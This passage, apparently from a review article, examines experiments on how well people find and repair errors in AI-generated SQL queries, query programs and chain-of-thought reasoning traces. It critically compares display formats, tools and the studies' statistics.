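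In the baseball trace, a doctoral student in machine learning found a different kind of fault. The model first gave a statistic with phrases such as "but I'm not sure", then repeated it in later steps as plain fact, although it had found no new evidence. The student also found that the model had started to consider Roy White, the right player, but dropped him without finishing the comparison.

These are impressive diagnoses, and a reader who saw only the final answers could hardly have made them. But Chen and colleagues present them as case studies, and for the whole group they report ratings and comments instead of how many people found the errors or how long they took. On a seven-point scale, participants gave the tool an average of 6.25 for locating errors and 6.00 for judging whether a solution was correct, but people can rate a tool highly and still miss errors with it.

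The paper also concludes that the tool helps people more than reading plain text does. None of the 16 participants diagnosed a trace in plain text, so they could only compare the tool with what they remembered or imagined of doing so.

It's also hard to say how much of any benefit came from seeing the steps and how much from the tool flagging suspicious ones. Chen and colleagues tested the tool's detector on 13 traces in which annotators had marked the errors. On average it caught 80.1% of the faulty steps in a trace, but only 30.6% of the steps it flagged were faulty. Asking GPT-5 whether each sentence contained an error caught fewer of the faulty steps (65.8%), but a larger share of its flags were correct (43.2%). Newer models would probably do better on both measures.

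Chen and colleagues chose to catch as many errors as possible and leave users to dismiss the false alarms. This seems sensible if users check each red mark. If they trust the marks without checking, the tool could lead them to reject sound reasoning. Both test traces were faulty, so the interviews can't show how often that would happen.

Participants found it easier to locate an error than to explain it. They could diagnose a factual error at once by reading the evidence, but subtle logical errors took longer and sometimes required knowledge of the subject. They couldn't fix errors because the tool doesn't let users edit the trace, and several asked for an editing feature.

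Many people never see a full trace. Chen and colleagues report that in March 2026 the chat interfaces of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI showed only a summary of the model's reasoning, while those of DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed the reasoning itself. ReasonDiag can also work on a summary, but it can't check steps that the summary leaves out.

### No direct test of KoPL against SPARQL

No published study appears to have had one group of people look for errors in KoPL or similar step-by-step programs while another group looked for the same errors in SPARQL queries. Several experiments are similar enough to be informative.

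Two studies tested whether people write queries better in steps. In *Human Factors Comparison of a Procedural and a Nonprocedural Query Language*, Welty and Stemple (1981) compared how well people wrote queries in SQL and in TABLET, a language that differed from SQL mainly in being more procedural, or step-by-step. More recently, in *An Empirical Study on the Possible Positive Effect of Imperative Constructs*, Davulcu, Hanenberg and colleagues gave 24 students a version of SQL that let them name the result of one query and use it in the next. Standard SQL can already do this with the keyword WITH, so the new version changed only how the language looked, but students took only 52% as long with it as with standard SQL.

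That is a big effect for a change of notation, and it's encouraging for languages like KoPL. But the task descriptions were divided into named steps, which suited the new version. More importantly, the students were writing queries, whereas someone checking an answer has to read one. Davulcu and colleagues considered a reading experiment but decided against it, partly because they expected readers to benefit little.

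People with some training may not find single queries very hard to read. In *Edge Labelled Graphs and Property Graphs* (2022), participants judged whether short queries were correct, in either Cypher or an extension of SPARQL. Most judged correctly, and overall results differed little between the languages. The largest gap was on a correct query that described a relation in the reverse direction, which 94% accepted in Cypher and 85% in the SPARQL extension. If people do this well on single queries, a step-by-step program has little room to help them do better, at least when the queries are short and the readers know the language.

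An interface can also help people a lot without showing them a program. *Path Outlines* (2020) compared a visual tool for browsing chains of linked facts with a SPARQL editor. Participants got 75% of the answers right with the visual tool and 50% with the editor, and their median time on the first task was 119 seconds with the visual tool and 480 with the editor. When the task asked how many documents had the chains, participants counted the chains instead nine times with the editor and never with the visual tool.

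None of these studies can show that the displayed steps caused a success, because every participant had them. People using VisKoP's graphical editor might have reached much of the 65.8% with the intermediate results switched off. The test still makes it very likely that people given detailed guidance can repair some faulty programs, since a few successes are enough to show that this is possible. Watching people work is also a good way to discover their strategies. Scores alone would not have revealed that an analyst had checked the answer against the wrong procedure.

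## Controlled experiments with database queries

A few experiments come closest to directly testing KoPL against SPARQL. They gave people faulty SQL queries and varied how much of the query's working participants could see. The findings range from no benefit to more than twice as many errors caught. Much of the disagreement arises because the experiments measured different skills.

### Repairing wrong queries

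In *An Empirical Study of Model Errors and User Error Discovery and Repair*, Ning, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to fix incorrect SQL queries that three parsers had generated for questions from Spider, the standard test set. Nine participants were novices, ten understood the syntax or had taken an introductory course, and seven were experienced. Software randomly assigned each query to one of four conditions.

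The baseline was direct editing, in which people looked at the result and changed the SQL by hand. The other three conditions each added an aid. The first was a copy of DIY, which explains a query in steps and offers drop-down menus for swapping names. The second was SQLVis, which draws the query as a graph of tables and columns. The third was a chatbot based on MISP, which asks the user multiple-choice questions about doubtful parts of a query and then rewrites it.

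| Aid | Correct repairs | Average time per correct repair |
|---|---|---|
| None (direct editing) | 55% | 110 seconds |
| Step explanations | 56% | 111 seconds |
| Query graph | 60% | 116 seconds |
| Dialogue | 53% | 129 seconds |

The differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance (p = 0.82, meaning that differences at least this large would occur 82% of the time if the aids had no effect). The aids slowed people down on easy queries, where a correct repair took 32 seconds by direct editing and 56 seconds with the step explanations.

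Step explanations may still help, since the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of ten percentage points. Each participant did about 5.5 tasks per condition, or roughly 143 per condition in all, so the margin of error on the difference between two conditions is about 12 percentage points.

The way Ning and colleagues counted tasks may also have hidden a benefit. When someone ignored the aid and fixed the query by hand, the researchers counted the task as direct editing. Experts used the step explanations on only 53% of the queries that came with them, while novices used them on 86%. One expert called the steps "very redundant and time-consuming" because most errors were obvious at a glance. The direct-editing baseline was therefore probably credited with many of the experts' quick successes, while novices did a larger share of the tasks counted under step explanations. Comparing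 people by the aid the software had assigned, whether or not they used it, would have avoided this problem.

More importantly, the experiment measured only repair. Ning and colleagues scored the final query and never asked participants to point to the faulty part. They also couldn't measure whether participants could detect errors, because all the starting queries were wrong.

The only evidence on whether the steps helped people locate errors comes from a questionnaire. Most participants found the step explanations effective for identifying errors, but half said the explanations weren't useful for repairing them. One participant said that an empty result from a subquery showed them something was wrong there. DIY's menus can replace one name with another but can't add a missing clause, so people often had to go back to editing the SQL. They also had little help in checking whether an edit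 had worked. The steps may therefore have helped people find errors that they then couldn't fix, but people's opinions of a tool are weak evidence for this.

How easily intermediate results reveal an error also depends on its type. Ning and colleagues classified 2,346 wrong queries from the three parsers, and only 28 had a wrong "and" or "or" in a condition, the error that is so easy to diagnose in the Germany and France example. In 213 queries, a value had the wrong capital letters. That can make a search return nothing, which a display of intermediate results would show immediately. But many of the others used the wrong table or column or left out a clause, and a step with one of these errors can still return a plausible list.

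### Simulated users

A repair tool can fail because the user doesn't find the error or because the tool can't carry out the correction. Researchers often test the tool alone by replacing the user with a program that already has the right answer.

*Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents STEPS, a system that lets people correct a database query by editing sentences that describe it. STEPS splits the query into clauses, puts them in the order in which a database would execute them, and describes each one using fixed rules. A person who reads "Keep the records where the year is greater than 2010" can change "greater than" to "at least", and STEPS then rewrites that clause and leaves the rest of the query unchanged.

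The simulated user compares the parser's query with the correct one, clause by clause. Wherever they differ, it writes a sentence describing the correct clause, passes it through a paraphrasing tool, and gives it to STEPS. This raised accuracy on Spider from 57.6% to 97.9%. With simulated users, MISP reached 64.4% and DIY 64.7%. NL-EDIT lets the user describe the mistake in free text and has a model turn the description into edits. Tian and colleagues couldn't get it to run, so they quote the 66.6% reported in its own paper.

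The 97.9% is an upper limit, because the simulated user finds every faulty step, knows the correction and never spoils a correct one. A simple formula separates the user's contribution from the tool's. Let a be the share of queries that the parser gets right and s the share of those that the user spoils. Let L be the share of wrong queries in which the user finds every fault and knows the correction, and T the share of those corrections that the tool carries out successfully. Then

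final accuracy = a(1 − s) + (1 − a) × L × T.

The simulation sets s to 0 and L to 1. With a at 57.6%, the results imply that T is about 95% for STEPS, 17% for DIY and 16% for MISP. So even a user who knew every error could fix only about one wrong query in six with DIY's menus. This helps explain why participants in Ning and colleagues' study rated the step explanations poorly for repair.

The 97.9% also depends on a perfect user. By the formula, if people found and understood the faults in only half of the wrong queries, STEPS would reach about 78%, even if they never made a correct query wrong. The best automatic parser in the paper's comparison scored 80.5% without a user. The simulated user's wording also favoured STEPS, because the same paraphrasing tool had helped to prepare the sentences that trained STEPS to interpret edits.

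Simulated users are also common in tests of systems that ask for help. In *HLR-SQL*, Eckmann, Urban and colleagues (2026) built an agent that writes a query in pieces, runs each piece, and uses a sample of the results to decide what to do next. It can also ask the user questions, such as whether a list of instructors should include external ones. They tested it on Spider questions after splitting the databases into more tables, so that the correct queries needed more joins, which match rows from different tables.

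Asking for help raised the agent's accuracy from 60.0% to 64.2% on queries with two joins, from 21.5% to 42.8% with six, and from 8.3% to 20.8% with twenty. But the "human" who answered was a second language model that had the correct SQL query in front of it. (Both were GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, so a current agent would probably start from a much higher level.)

Real users would often know less. In a sample of 1,446 of the agent's questions, 69% were about how the database was organised, such as "In which column is the 'genre' stored?" Eckmann and colleagues point out that answering these doesn't require SQL. It does require knowing the database, though, and many people use a text-to-SQL system because they lack that knowledge.

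They also instructed the agent to ask for help after an error message or when it detected a possible ambiguity. A query may run and return a plausible but wrong answer without meeting either condition, and users most need a warning about these errors.

### Editable steps with real users

Tian and colleagues also tested STEPS with 24 people, 10 of whom had never used SQL. Each person spent ten minutes on eight tasks with each of three tools. They typed the question themselves, looked at the result, and corrected the query if they thought it was wrong. On average they got 5.7 tasks right with STEPS, 3.5 with DIY and 1.7 with MISP. The STEPS average is 71%, well below the simulated user's 97.9%.

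*SQLucid* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2024) added two features to STEPS. When a user clicks on a step, the system runs the query up to that point on the whole database and shows the intermediate result. Hovering over a name in a sentence highlights the matching table or column. In the paper's example, a user asks about the first quarter of 2022, sees that one step keeps only the records for January, and changes "January" to "between January and March". She also adds a step for the year, which the parser had ignored.

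Thirty people compared SQLucid with DIY and MISP, again with eight tasks and ten minutes for each tool. Half of them had never used SQL. The headline accuracy figures are shares of the tasks that people finished, so they leave out tasks that people skipped or never reached. Multiplying by the number finished gives accuracy over all eight:

| | MISP | DIY | SQLucid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks finished, out of 8 | 3.0 | 5.4 | 6.6 |
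| Correct, as a share of finished tasks | 56% | 67% | 85% |
| Correct, as a share of all 8 tasks | 21% | 45% | 70% |

SQLucid's lead over DIY grows from 18 points to 25 because its users were faster as well as more accurate. Its apparent improvement over the parser shrinks, however. Tian and colleagues say that SQLucid raised accuracy from 48%, the share of first drafts that were correct, to 85%, but these percentages have different denominators.

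The 48% seems to cover every task that people started, including those they later skipped. People skipped about 0.3 tasks each with SQLucid, so they started about 6.9 and got about 5.6 right, or 81%. For all eight tasks, if the parser would also have been right 48% of the time on those that nobody reached, the improvement is from 48% to 70%. That is still a big gain, but it's 22 points instead of 37. (The 70% also penalises people for running out of time, so the 81% is a fairer measure of how well they corrected the queries they saw.)

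On the same assumption, people using the other two tools, DIY and MISP, would have got more tasks right by accepting every first draft unread. The drafts were right 48% of the time in DIY and 51% in MISP, while users finished with 45% and 21% of the eight tasks correct. Most of that loss came from tasks they skipped or had no time for, so checking can reduce the number of tasks people finish even when it works.

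SQLucid also gives some evidence about how often people mistakenly change correct drafts. In 48% of tasks, the first draft was right and the user left the steps unedited. In 47%, the first draft was wrong, and in the remaining 5%, the user rephrased the question or skipped the task. Such mistakes therefore seem unlikely to have been common, though the paper doesn't count them separately.

The two user studies may not be independent. Their average results for DIY and MISP are almost identical, sessions averaged 79 minutes in both, and participant 12 makes nearly the same comment about learning SQL in each. If some participants' data appear in both papers, the SQLucid study adds less confirmation than a study with 30 new participants would.

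### Why the results differ

Ning and colleagues found no gain from step explanations, while the STEPS and SQLucid studies found large gains. The main reason is probably that the tools differed in how they let people fix an error once they had found it. SQLucid lets people rewrite any step in ordinary words or add a missing one, while DIY limits them to its menus.

The studies also made different comparisons. Ning and colleagues' participants could edit the SQL by hand in every condition, so the experiment tested whether step explanations improved on direct editing. Participants in the STEPS study could see the SQL but couldn't edit it, and they compared STEPS with the two tools that could carry out only about a sixth of a perfect user's corrections. The results are compatible because editable sentences can be much better than menus without being better than direct editing for someone who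 knows SQL. No controlled experiment has compared either STEPS or SQLucid with direct editing.

The mix of tasks exaggerates the gap further. All of Ning and colleagues' queries were wrong, whereas about half of SQLucid's first drafts needed no repair, which raises its accuracy before the user does anything. Based on the published averages, SQLucid's users repaired roughly two thirds of the wrong drafts they started on, compared with 53% to 60% for Ning and colleagues' participants. The errors and users differed, so this comparison is rough, but the gap looks far smaller than the one between 85% and 56%.

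Tian and colleagues tested their own tools. They rebuilt DIY from its published description because its designers hadn't released the code, and they gave people a six-minute tutorial for STEPS and a two-minute one for DIY. They reasonably explain that STEPS has more features, but participants may still have guessed which tool the researchers had built. All 30 people in the SQLucid study said they preferred SQLucid.

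There is no sign that the group hides disappointing results, though. Several of the STEPS and SQLucid researchers also worked on the experiment with Ning and colleagues, which found no benefit, and the SQLucid paper cites that result as a reason for building a new tool.

### Removing the intermediate results

SQLucid differs from DIY in so many ways that the comparison can't show which feature helped. A smaller experiment in the same paper comes much closer to testing the central claim about intermediate results. Eight new participants, four of whom had never used SQL, tried four versions of SQLucid. All four versions had the editable sentences. One had nothing else, one added the highlighting, one added the intermediate results, and one added both. The tasks and time limits were the same as before.

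| Version | Tasks finished, out of 8 | Correct, of finished tasks | Correct, of all 8 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences only | 4.9 | 81.6% | 50% |
| Sentences and highlighting | 5.5 | 83.1% | 57% |
| Sentences and intermediate results | 5.9 | 83.5% | 62% |
| All three | 6.4 | 84.3% | 67% |

Intermediate results let people finish about one more task in ten minutes, with or without the highlighting. Accuracy on the tasks people finished barely changed, rising by 1.9 points without the highlighting and 1.2 points with it. People also skipped slightly fewer tasks with intermediate results, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

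Tian and colleagues report statistically significant differences in how many tasks people finished and how many they got right. They also appear to report a significant difference in accuracy, with a p-value of 0.012, but this doesn't fit their table. The differences in accuracy were less than three points, which is far too small to be significant with eight participants whose accuracy varied with standard deviations of 8 to 16 points. The same p-value appears for a different measure in the paper's first study, so it may be a copying error.

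The most direct test available supports the idea that intermediate results make checking faster, but it gives no good evidence that they make people's final answers more reliable. With only eight participants, it can't rule out a useful improvement in reliability either. Participants could read a description of every step in all four versions, so the experiment tested what executed results add to a readable program, not how programs compare with undivided queries.

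The effect on confidence was clearer. People felt most confident with all the features switched on, and one said that intermediate results "give me confidence about the final outcome". Accuracy on finished tasks barely changed, so the extra confidence isn't obviously a good thing, although people may just have been more comfortable with judgements that were already mostly right.

### Checking a query block by block

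The best evidence that dividing a query helps people notice errors comes from a newer experiment with no intermediate results. In *Optimizing Query Decomposition for Reliable Validation*, Zhang, Roy and Yang (2026) built DecoVal, which splits a long SQL query into smaller queries called blocks. The software checks that the blocks recombine into exactly the original query, including any errors.

For each block, a language model writes a sentence describing what the block should do, using the user's question and the surrounding blocks but not the block's own SQL. The reader can then check the SQL against this description. This avoids the problem in Gu and colleagues' study, where an analyst worked out the expected result from the faulty procedure. The reader accepts or rejects each block, and the whole query is rejected if any block is.

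Twenty students who knew SQL each checked one query whole and another in blocks. The queries answered two questions from BEAVER, a test set based on companies' and universities' real databases, and some were right. After dropping two correct queries that too few people had checked, Zhang and colleagues had 17 judgements for each format:

| | Whole query | Blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong queries rejected | 4 of 11 | 10 of 11 |
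| Correct queries accepted | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Median time on wrong queries | 486 seconds | 931 seconds |
| Median time on correct queries | 947 seconds | 708 seconds |

The improvement in detection is large. If all the judgements were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide, in either direction, about 2% of the time. But the experiment used only four different wrong queries, so it's uncertain how far the result extends to other errors.

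Nobody rejected a correct query in either format. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how often people would reject correct queries in general, because six acceptances out of six are compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 40%.

People also located the errors well. In nine of the ten rejections in the block format, they rejected the faulty block or a block that used its output. Counting the second kind as a success is a little generous, since someone who rejects a later block may have missed where the problem started. There is no comparable figure for whole queries because people didn't have to mark where a rejected query went wrong.

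Their written explanations suggest most could have done so. Across both formats, 12 of the 14 explanations for rejecting a wrong query named the actual defect, such as a condition that kept only one of several tied rows. Blocks may therefore have helped mainly by getting people to notice errors.

Several things could account for this, and the experiment changed them all together. The blocks were shorter, each had a sentence to check against, and people had to give a verdict on every one, so they couldn't skim past a difficult part as they could in a whole query. The extra time on wrong queries fits the idea that people looked harder, but Zhang and colleagues suggest another reason, that people reading a whole query could stop as soon as they spotted an error.

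Tests of DecoVal with language models as checkers help separate the effect of splitting a query into blocks from the effect of judging it repeatedly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol caught 25.1% of 243 wrong queries when it read each one whole. When it read the whole query once for every block that DecoVal would have made, and rejected the query if it found fault in any reading, it caught 34.2%. When it checked the blocks themselves, it caught 39.9%. More than half of the gain therefore came from repeated judgements. A similar control for people would ask them to check the whole query several times.

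Splitting queries into smaller blocks also makes a checker more likely to reject correct ones. When Zhang and colleagues increased the average number of blocks to 7.9, three models caught 27 to 35 percentage points more of the errors than they did with whole queries, but accepted 29 to 35 points fewer of the correct queries. For two of the models, the gain and the loss were almost equal, so like Ben in the earlier example, they had mostly become more likely to call any query wrong. People may behave differently, but the result is a good reason to include plenty of correct queries in future experiments.

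Some errors are easier to see in the whole query. In one case, an early step kept rows with missing values, and a later step turned those rows into unwanted extra results. Each step looked right on its own, and GPT-5.6 Sol accepted them all, but it rejected the query when it was given the steps together.

### How often parsers are wrong in 2026

How much people need to check a parser's output depends on how often it fails, which now depends mainly on the database. By 2023, systems built on GPT-4 answered about 87% of Spider's questions correctly. Spider's databases are small and tidy, and its queries average about half a join each.

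Business databases are much harder. For their tests of model checkers, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-6 Luna write queries for 270 questions from BEAVER and 35 from Spider 2.0, a harder successor to Spider. The model got 17% of the BEAVER questions and 46% of the Spider 2.0 questions right.

Those figures probably understate what the best systems can do. Zhang and colleagues used a prompting method from 2023, and they drew equal numbers of BEAVER questions from nine categories instead of keeping the natural mix. Answer keys for such tests also contain mistakes. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* checked the 12 reference queries it took from another test set, BIRD, and found that one belonged to a different question. Still, a parser that is nearly perfect on Spider can be wrong most of the time on a company's data.

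*Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* also tested how well people handle a parser's mistakes without a step display. Ten people who knew SQL used a commercial system based on GPT-4o, which showed them an editable query, and ten others wrote their own SQL. The group using the system took 31% less time per question but got 46% right, compared with 64% for those who wrote their own. The accuracy gap could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and part of it comes from one session in which the system kept timing out.

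Just over half of the wrong answers in the parser group came from queries that ran normally and returned a plausible result. One question was how many authors were named Adam. Four of the ten people submitted a query that also matched surnames such as Adams, so it returned 39 instead of 21. The error can't be seen from the number 39 alone, but a list of the authors before the count would have included Douglas Adams. A step-by-step display could expose extra items like this, although the experiment didn't test such a display.

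People can also ask a language model to find the fault. In *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?*, Sullivan, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave 16 participants up to four difficult queries that the participants knew were wrong. Participants could use ChatGPT and a search engine for three of the tasks, and only the search engine for the fourth. They repaired the query correctly in 23 of 43 attempts with ChatGPT and in 1 of 16 without it. Sullivan and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory because the numbers of tasks were so uneven, but the difference is large.

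GPT-5.4 working alone fixed between 90% and 100% of the same queries when asked to debug them, while people with access to it or to GPT-5.5 fixed 53%. Some ran out of time, but many also gave the model very little information. Of 60 prompts that included or referred to SQL, only five supplied the full query, the task and the layout of the database. Some people, including one who asked for "just a small hint", held back on purpose because they wanted to solve the problem themselves.

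In Sullivan and colleagues' study, participants spent a median of 5.5 minutes per task working out what the query did and what it was supposed to do, and a median of 1.3 minutes fixing it. During the first stage, nine of the 16 changed the query to see an intermediate result or isolate one part of it, although nobody had told them to and ChatGPT was usually available to explain the code.

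## Controlled experiments on finding the faulty step in a reasoning trace

Someone who doubts a database query can run part of it and look at the result, as many of Sullivan and colleagues' participants did. A plain reasoning trace can't be run, so readers can only follow the steps or solve the problem themselves and compare. How a display arranges the steps could therefore matter a good deal.

### The same solution in four displays

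Zhou and colleagues ran an experiment with 125 undergraduates at two American universities. Each student used one of four displays to check ten solutions, each four to seven steps long, to school mathematics problems. The students decided whether each solution was correct and, if they thought it wasn't, typed in the step where it went wrong.

The first display was ordinary text. The second showed the text one step at a time. The third was the code-like display with playback buttons, and the fourth drew the solution as a graph, with quantities in boxes and lines for the operations connecting them. All three interactive displays listed the numbers given in the problem and showed each quantity in the same colour wherever it appeared.

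| Display | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step named | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Interactive pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

According to the paper's tests, both kinds of accuracy were significantly higher with each interactive display than with plain text. Accuracy didn't differ significantly among the three interactive displays, and the time people took didn't differ significantly between any two displays.

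The share of solutions that students judged correctly is hard to interpret, because every display's average is below the 90% that a student would have scored by always answering "incorrect". Students who used the graph may have been better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, or they may have been more willing to answer "incorrect". Each student saw only one correct solution, so there were only about 31 chances per display for a student to wrongly call a correct solution incorrect.

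Location accuracy is much harder to inflate by objecting to everything, because a student would still have had to pick the faulty step out of four to seven. A random guess would be right only 14% to 25% of the time.

The paper leaves unclear whether the location figures cover all the faulty solutions or only those that students flagged. Under either reading, students found the faulty step more often with the graph than with plain text, by about 18 percentage points or more. The overall scores imply that students flagged between 71% and 82% of the faulty solutions with plain text and between 84% and 95% with the graph. If the location figures cover only flagged solutions, students found the faulty step in 47% to 54% of all the faulty solutions with plain text and in 72% to 81% with the graph.

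The explanation for the graph's benefit depends on which solutions the figures cover. If they cover all faulty solutions, then students using plain text named the right step for at least 81% of the errors they noticed, so the graph may have helped mainly by getting students to notice errors. If they cover only flagged solutions, the graph also helped students locate an error once they knew there was one.

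Some of the statistics in the paper must be wrong. It reports the same overall test result, H = 13.12 with p = 0.004, for judging solutions, for naming the faulty step and for time. Three sets of data would almost never produce the same value. That result is especially implausible for time, where the averages differed by less than 7 seconds and the standard deviations were around 40 seconds. One follow-up test on naming the faulty step has a U statistic of 300.8, but U can only be a whole number or end in .5.

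The main finding is probably still correct despite these mistakes, because the follow-up tests each have their own figures and a gap of 19 points between groups of about 31 people is large. Still, someone should recalculate the results from the raw data before a designer relies on them.

### Which part of the display helped?

The interactive displays shared several features that plain text lacked, and any of them could explain the improvement. For example, if a solution to the bathroom-floor problem used 12-inch tiles instead of six-inch ones, a reader could catch the error by comparing that step with the list of given figures. They wouldn't need a graph or playback buttons, so a printed page with the same list might work as well.

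The graph scored highest, but the experiment gives no good evidence that it's better than coloured text with a list of figures. The experiment also can't show which types of error the displays help with. Zhou and colleagues found no significant difference between displays for any of the nine error types and suggest that the benefits apply across types. But each student saw only one solution of each type, so each comparison had about 31 judgements per display and could easily have missed a large difference.

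Zhou and colleagues say they included few correct solutions because a balanced test with all nine error types would have needed 18 solutions per student, and they worried about fatigue. They could have kept the test to ten solutions by giving each student five correct ones and five with different error types, and varying the error types between students.

The students were also checking problems written for much younger children. Being able to solve a problem helps a great deal in checking a solution, even though the two are different skills, as Zhou and colleagues argue. A student who works out that the floor is 50 square feet and then sees the answer 60 knows there is an error before reading any of the steps. People who consult a system because they can't answer the question themselves don't have this advantage.

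### Six ways of writing out the reasoning

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion about structure. They had OpenAI's GPT-5 solve each problem under six different sets of instructions:

- **Plain chain of thought:** reason step by step.
- **Plan-and-Solve:** write a plan, then carry it out.
- **Least-to-Most:** split the problem into smaller questions and answer them in order.
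- **Buffer of Thoughts:** find a general template for this kind of problem and fill it in.
- **Self-Consistency:** generate several chains of reasoning and take the most common answer.
- **Standard:** answer the question, with no instruction to reason.

The problems were school mathematics, logic puzzles, and factual questions that require combining several pieces of information. Lim and colleagues kept only problems that GPT-5 answered correctly under all six sets of instructions, then put a single error into some of the traces, either a wrong calculation or a false premise. Fifty people recruited from university classes each looked for errors in six traces for one problem, one trace in each format. Only some of the six contained an error.

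| Format | Correct traces flagged | Faulty step named, when people picked a step | Faulty step named, of all faulty traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chain of thought | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 21 of 24 (88%) |
| Least-to-Most | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 19 of 26 (73%) |
| Self-Consistency | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 30 of 46 (65%) |
| Standard | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 15 of 26 (58%) |
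| Plan-and-Solve | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| Buffer of Thoughts | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 12 of 27 (44%) |

Lim and colleagues report location accuracy only for faulty traces where people picked a step. The last column also includes faulty traces that people accepted as correct or couldn't decide about. Plain chain of thought still comes first, with 88% compared with 50% for Plan-and-Solve. If the judgements were all independent, chance would produce a gap at least this wide about 1% of the time. But six formats make 15 pairs, so a gap this wide in one of them is less surprising.

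The evidence that plain chain of thought is better than Least-to-Most is weak. When people picked a step, they picked the wrong one once with plain chain of thought and twice with Least-to-Most.

The false-alarm rates are even less certain. Plan-and-Solve and Least-to-Most each had five false alarms, and plain chain of thought had two. Chance could easily produce a difference of three false alarms.

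People could also answer "I cannot determine", which Lim and colleagues counted as flagging an error. On the faulty traces, nobody gave this answer for plain chain of thought, but two people did for Plan-and-Solve and three did for Least-to-Most. Some of the false alarms on correct traces may likewise have come from people who were unsure. A display that leaves people unsure has a different problem from one that makes them see errors that aren't there.

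The formats also weren't tested on the same mix of problems, so part of the difference in results between them could come from the subject matter. For the factual questions, Lim and colleagues put errors only into Least-to-Most and Buffer of Thoughts traces, because the other four formats didn't allow a clean edit. People looked for planted errors in those four formats only on mathematics and logic problems.

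People could find the faulty step without understanding what was wrong with it. Lim and colleagues asked participants who picked the right step what kind of error it contained. Across all six formats, they answered correctly in only 43 of 109 cases, and in none of the 12 cases with Plan-and-Solve. Some of the answers marked wrong may be defensible, since a wrong number can look like either a bad calculation or a false assumption. But someone who can't say what is wrong with a step may struggle to fix it.

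### Seeing the same problem six times

The biggest weakness of the experiment is that each person saw the same problem in every format. By the third or fourth version, they had usually seen a correct solution, so they could look for the trace that differed from the others. In ordinary use, people rarely have five other solutions to compare.

This probably made errors much easier to detect. People flagged 94% of the faulty traces overall, and 25 of 26 in the standard format, where the model had no instruction to show its reasoning. A previous version could also mislead people, since someone who missed the error in a faulty trace might have rejected the correct one that followed.

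Lim and colleagues showed the formats in random order, so no format should have benefited consistently. But the task still involved comparing versions, unlike ordinary checking. Using only the first version each person saw would avoid this problem but leave about eight people per format, perhaps four of them with a faulty trace.

Zhou and colleagues' design avoids this because each student used one display and never saw the same problem twice. An ideal experiment would combine that design with Lim and colleagues' much better balance of faulty and correct traces.

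### What people prefer

Lim and colleagues emphasise that the formats people preferred were not the ones that helped them most. When asked which format was most helpful overall, 13 of the 50 people chose Plan-and-Solve, 11 chose plain chain of thought and 11 chose Least-to-Most. But a two-vote lead is too small to show that people generally prefer Plan-and-Solve.

Their answers to more specific questions matched their performance better. Sixteen people said plain chain of thought made it easiest to detect wrong steps, and only six said this of Plan-and-Solve. Thirteen chose Least-to-Most for finding where the reasoning went wrong, 10 chose plain chain of thought and five chose Plan-and-Solve. People were also best at locating errors in the first two of these formats.

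People therefore seem to have had some idea of which formats helped them find errors. Plan-and-Solve did better on other questions, such as which format made people most confident in deciding whether to trust the reasoning. People can reasonably value a plan for reasons unrelated to finding mistakes, so a general question about usefulness is a poor substitute for an error-finding test.

In the study by Zhou and colleagues, students' ratings of the displays mostly matched their performance. The graph got the highest ratings for understanding and for identifying errors, and the students who used it had the highest scores. Students who used interactive text gave it lower ratings for identifying errors, although they named the faulty step almost as often as those who used pseudo-code. Each student rated only the display they had used, so these ratings aren't direct comparisons.

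### Why structure helped in one experiment and not the other

In one experiment, graphs and colour-coded steps beat plain text, but in the other, plain chain of thought did at least as well as every more elaborate format. The results are compatible because the experiments varied different things.

Zhou and colleagues presented the same solution in different formats. The graph and the plain text contained the same calculations and the same error, and the interactive versions added ways to navigate and compare figures. Lim and colleagues instead changed what the model wrote and kept the display static. A Plan-and-Solve trace contains a plan that the plain trace doesn't have, and they acknowledge that it may also differ in length and wording.

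The "plain" formats also differed. Lim and colleagues divided every trace into numbered steps, so their plain chain of thought already had some of the structure that Zhou and colleagues' interactive displays provided.

Extra text can make an error harder to place. Suppose the plan for the bathroom floor is to multiply the number of tiles by six and call the result square feet, and the later steps follow it correctly. The error is in the plan, but a reader could reasonably point to the later step where the multiplication gives a ridiculous area, which would count as a miss. I don't know how many of the nine misses with Plan-and-Solve were like this, but it would explain why people noticed nearly all the errors in that format and then often picked the wrong step.

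Participants in Lim and colleagues' study also didn't find the structured traces easier to follow. When asked which step mattered most for the answer, they agreed less with one another about Least-to-Most and Buffer of Thoughts traces than about plain ones, although agreement was low for all of them.

Structure may help when it makes existing steps easier to compare, and stop helping when it gives people more to read. Nobody has tested this directly. An experimenter could present plain and Plan-and-Solve traces, each as static text and in an interactive display, and assign different people to each of the four versions.

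### Planted errors and real ones

Both experiments used injected errors, which people may find easier or harder to spot than the ones models make on their own.

The mix of errors in these experiments may be quite different from the mistakes real models make. Zhou and colleagues used nine error types equally often, and Lim and colleagues used only wrong calculations and false premises. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined unaltered reasoning from six models that judged moral situations shown in images and text. The most common fault was leaving out an important premise or step.

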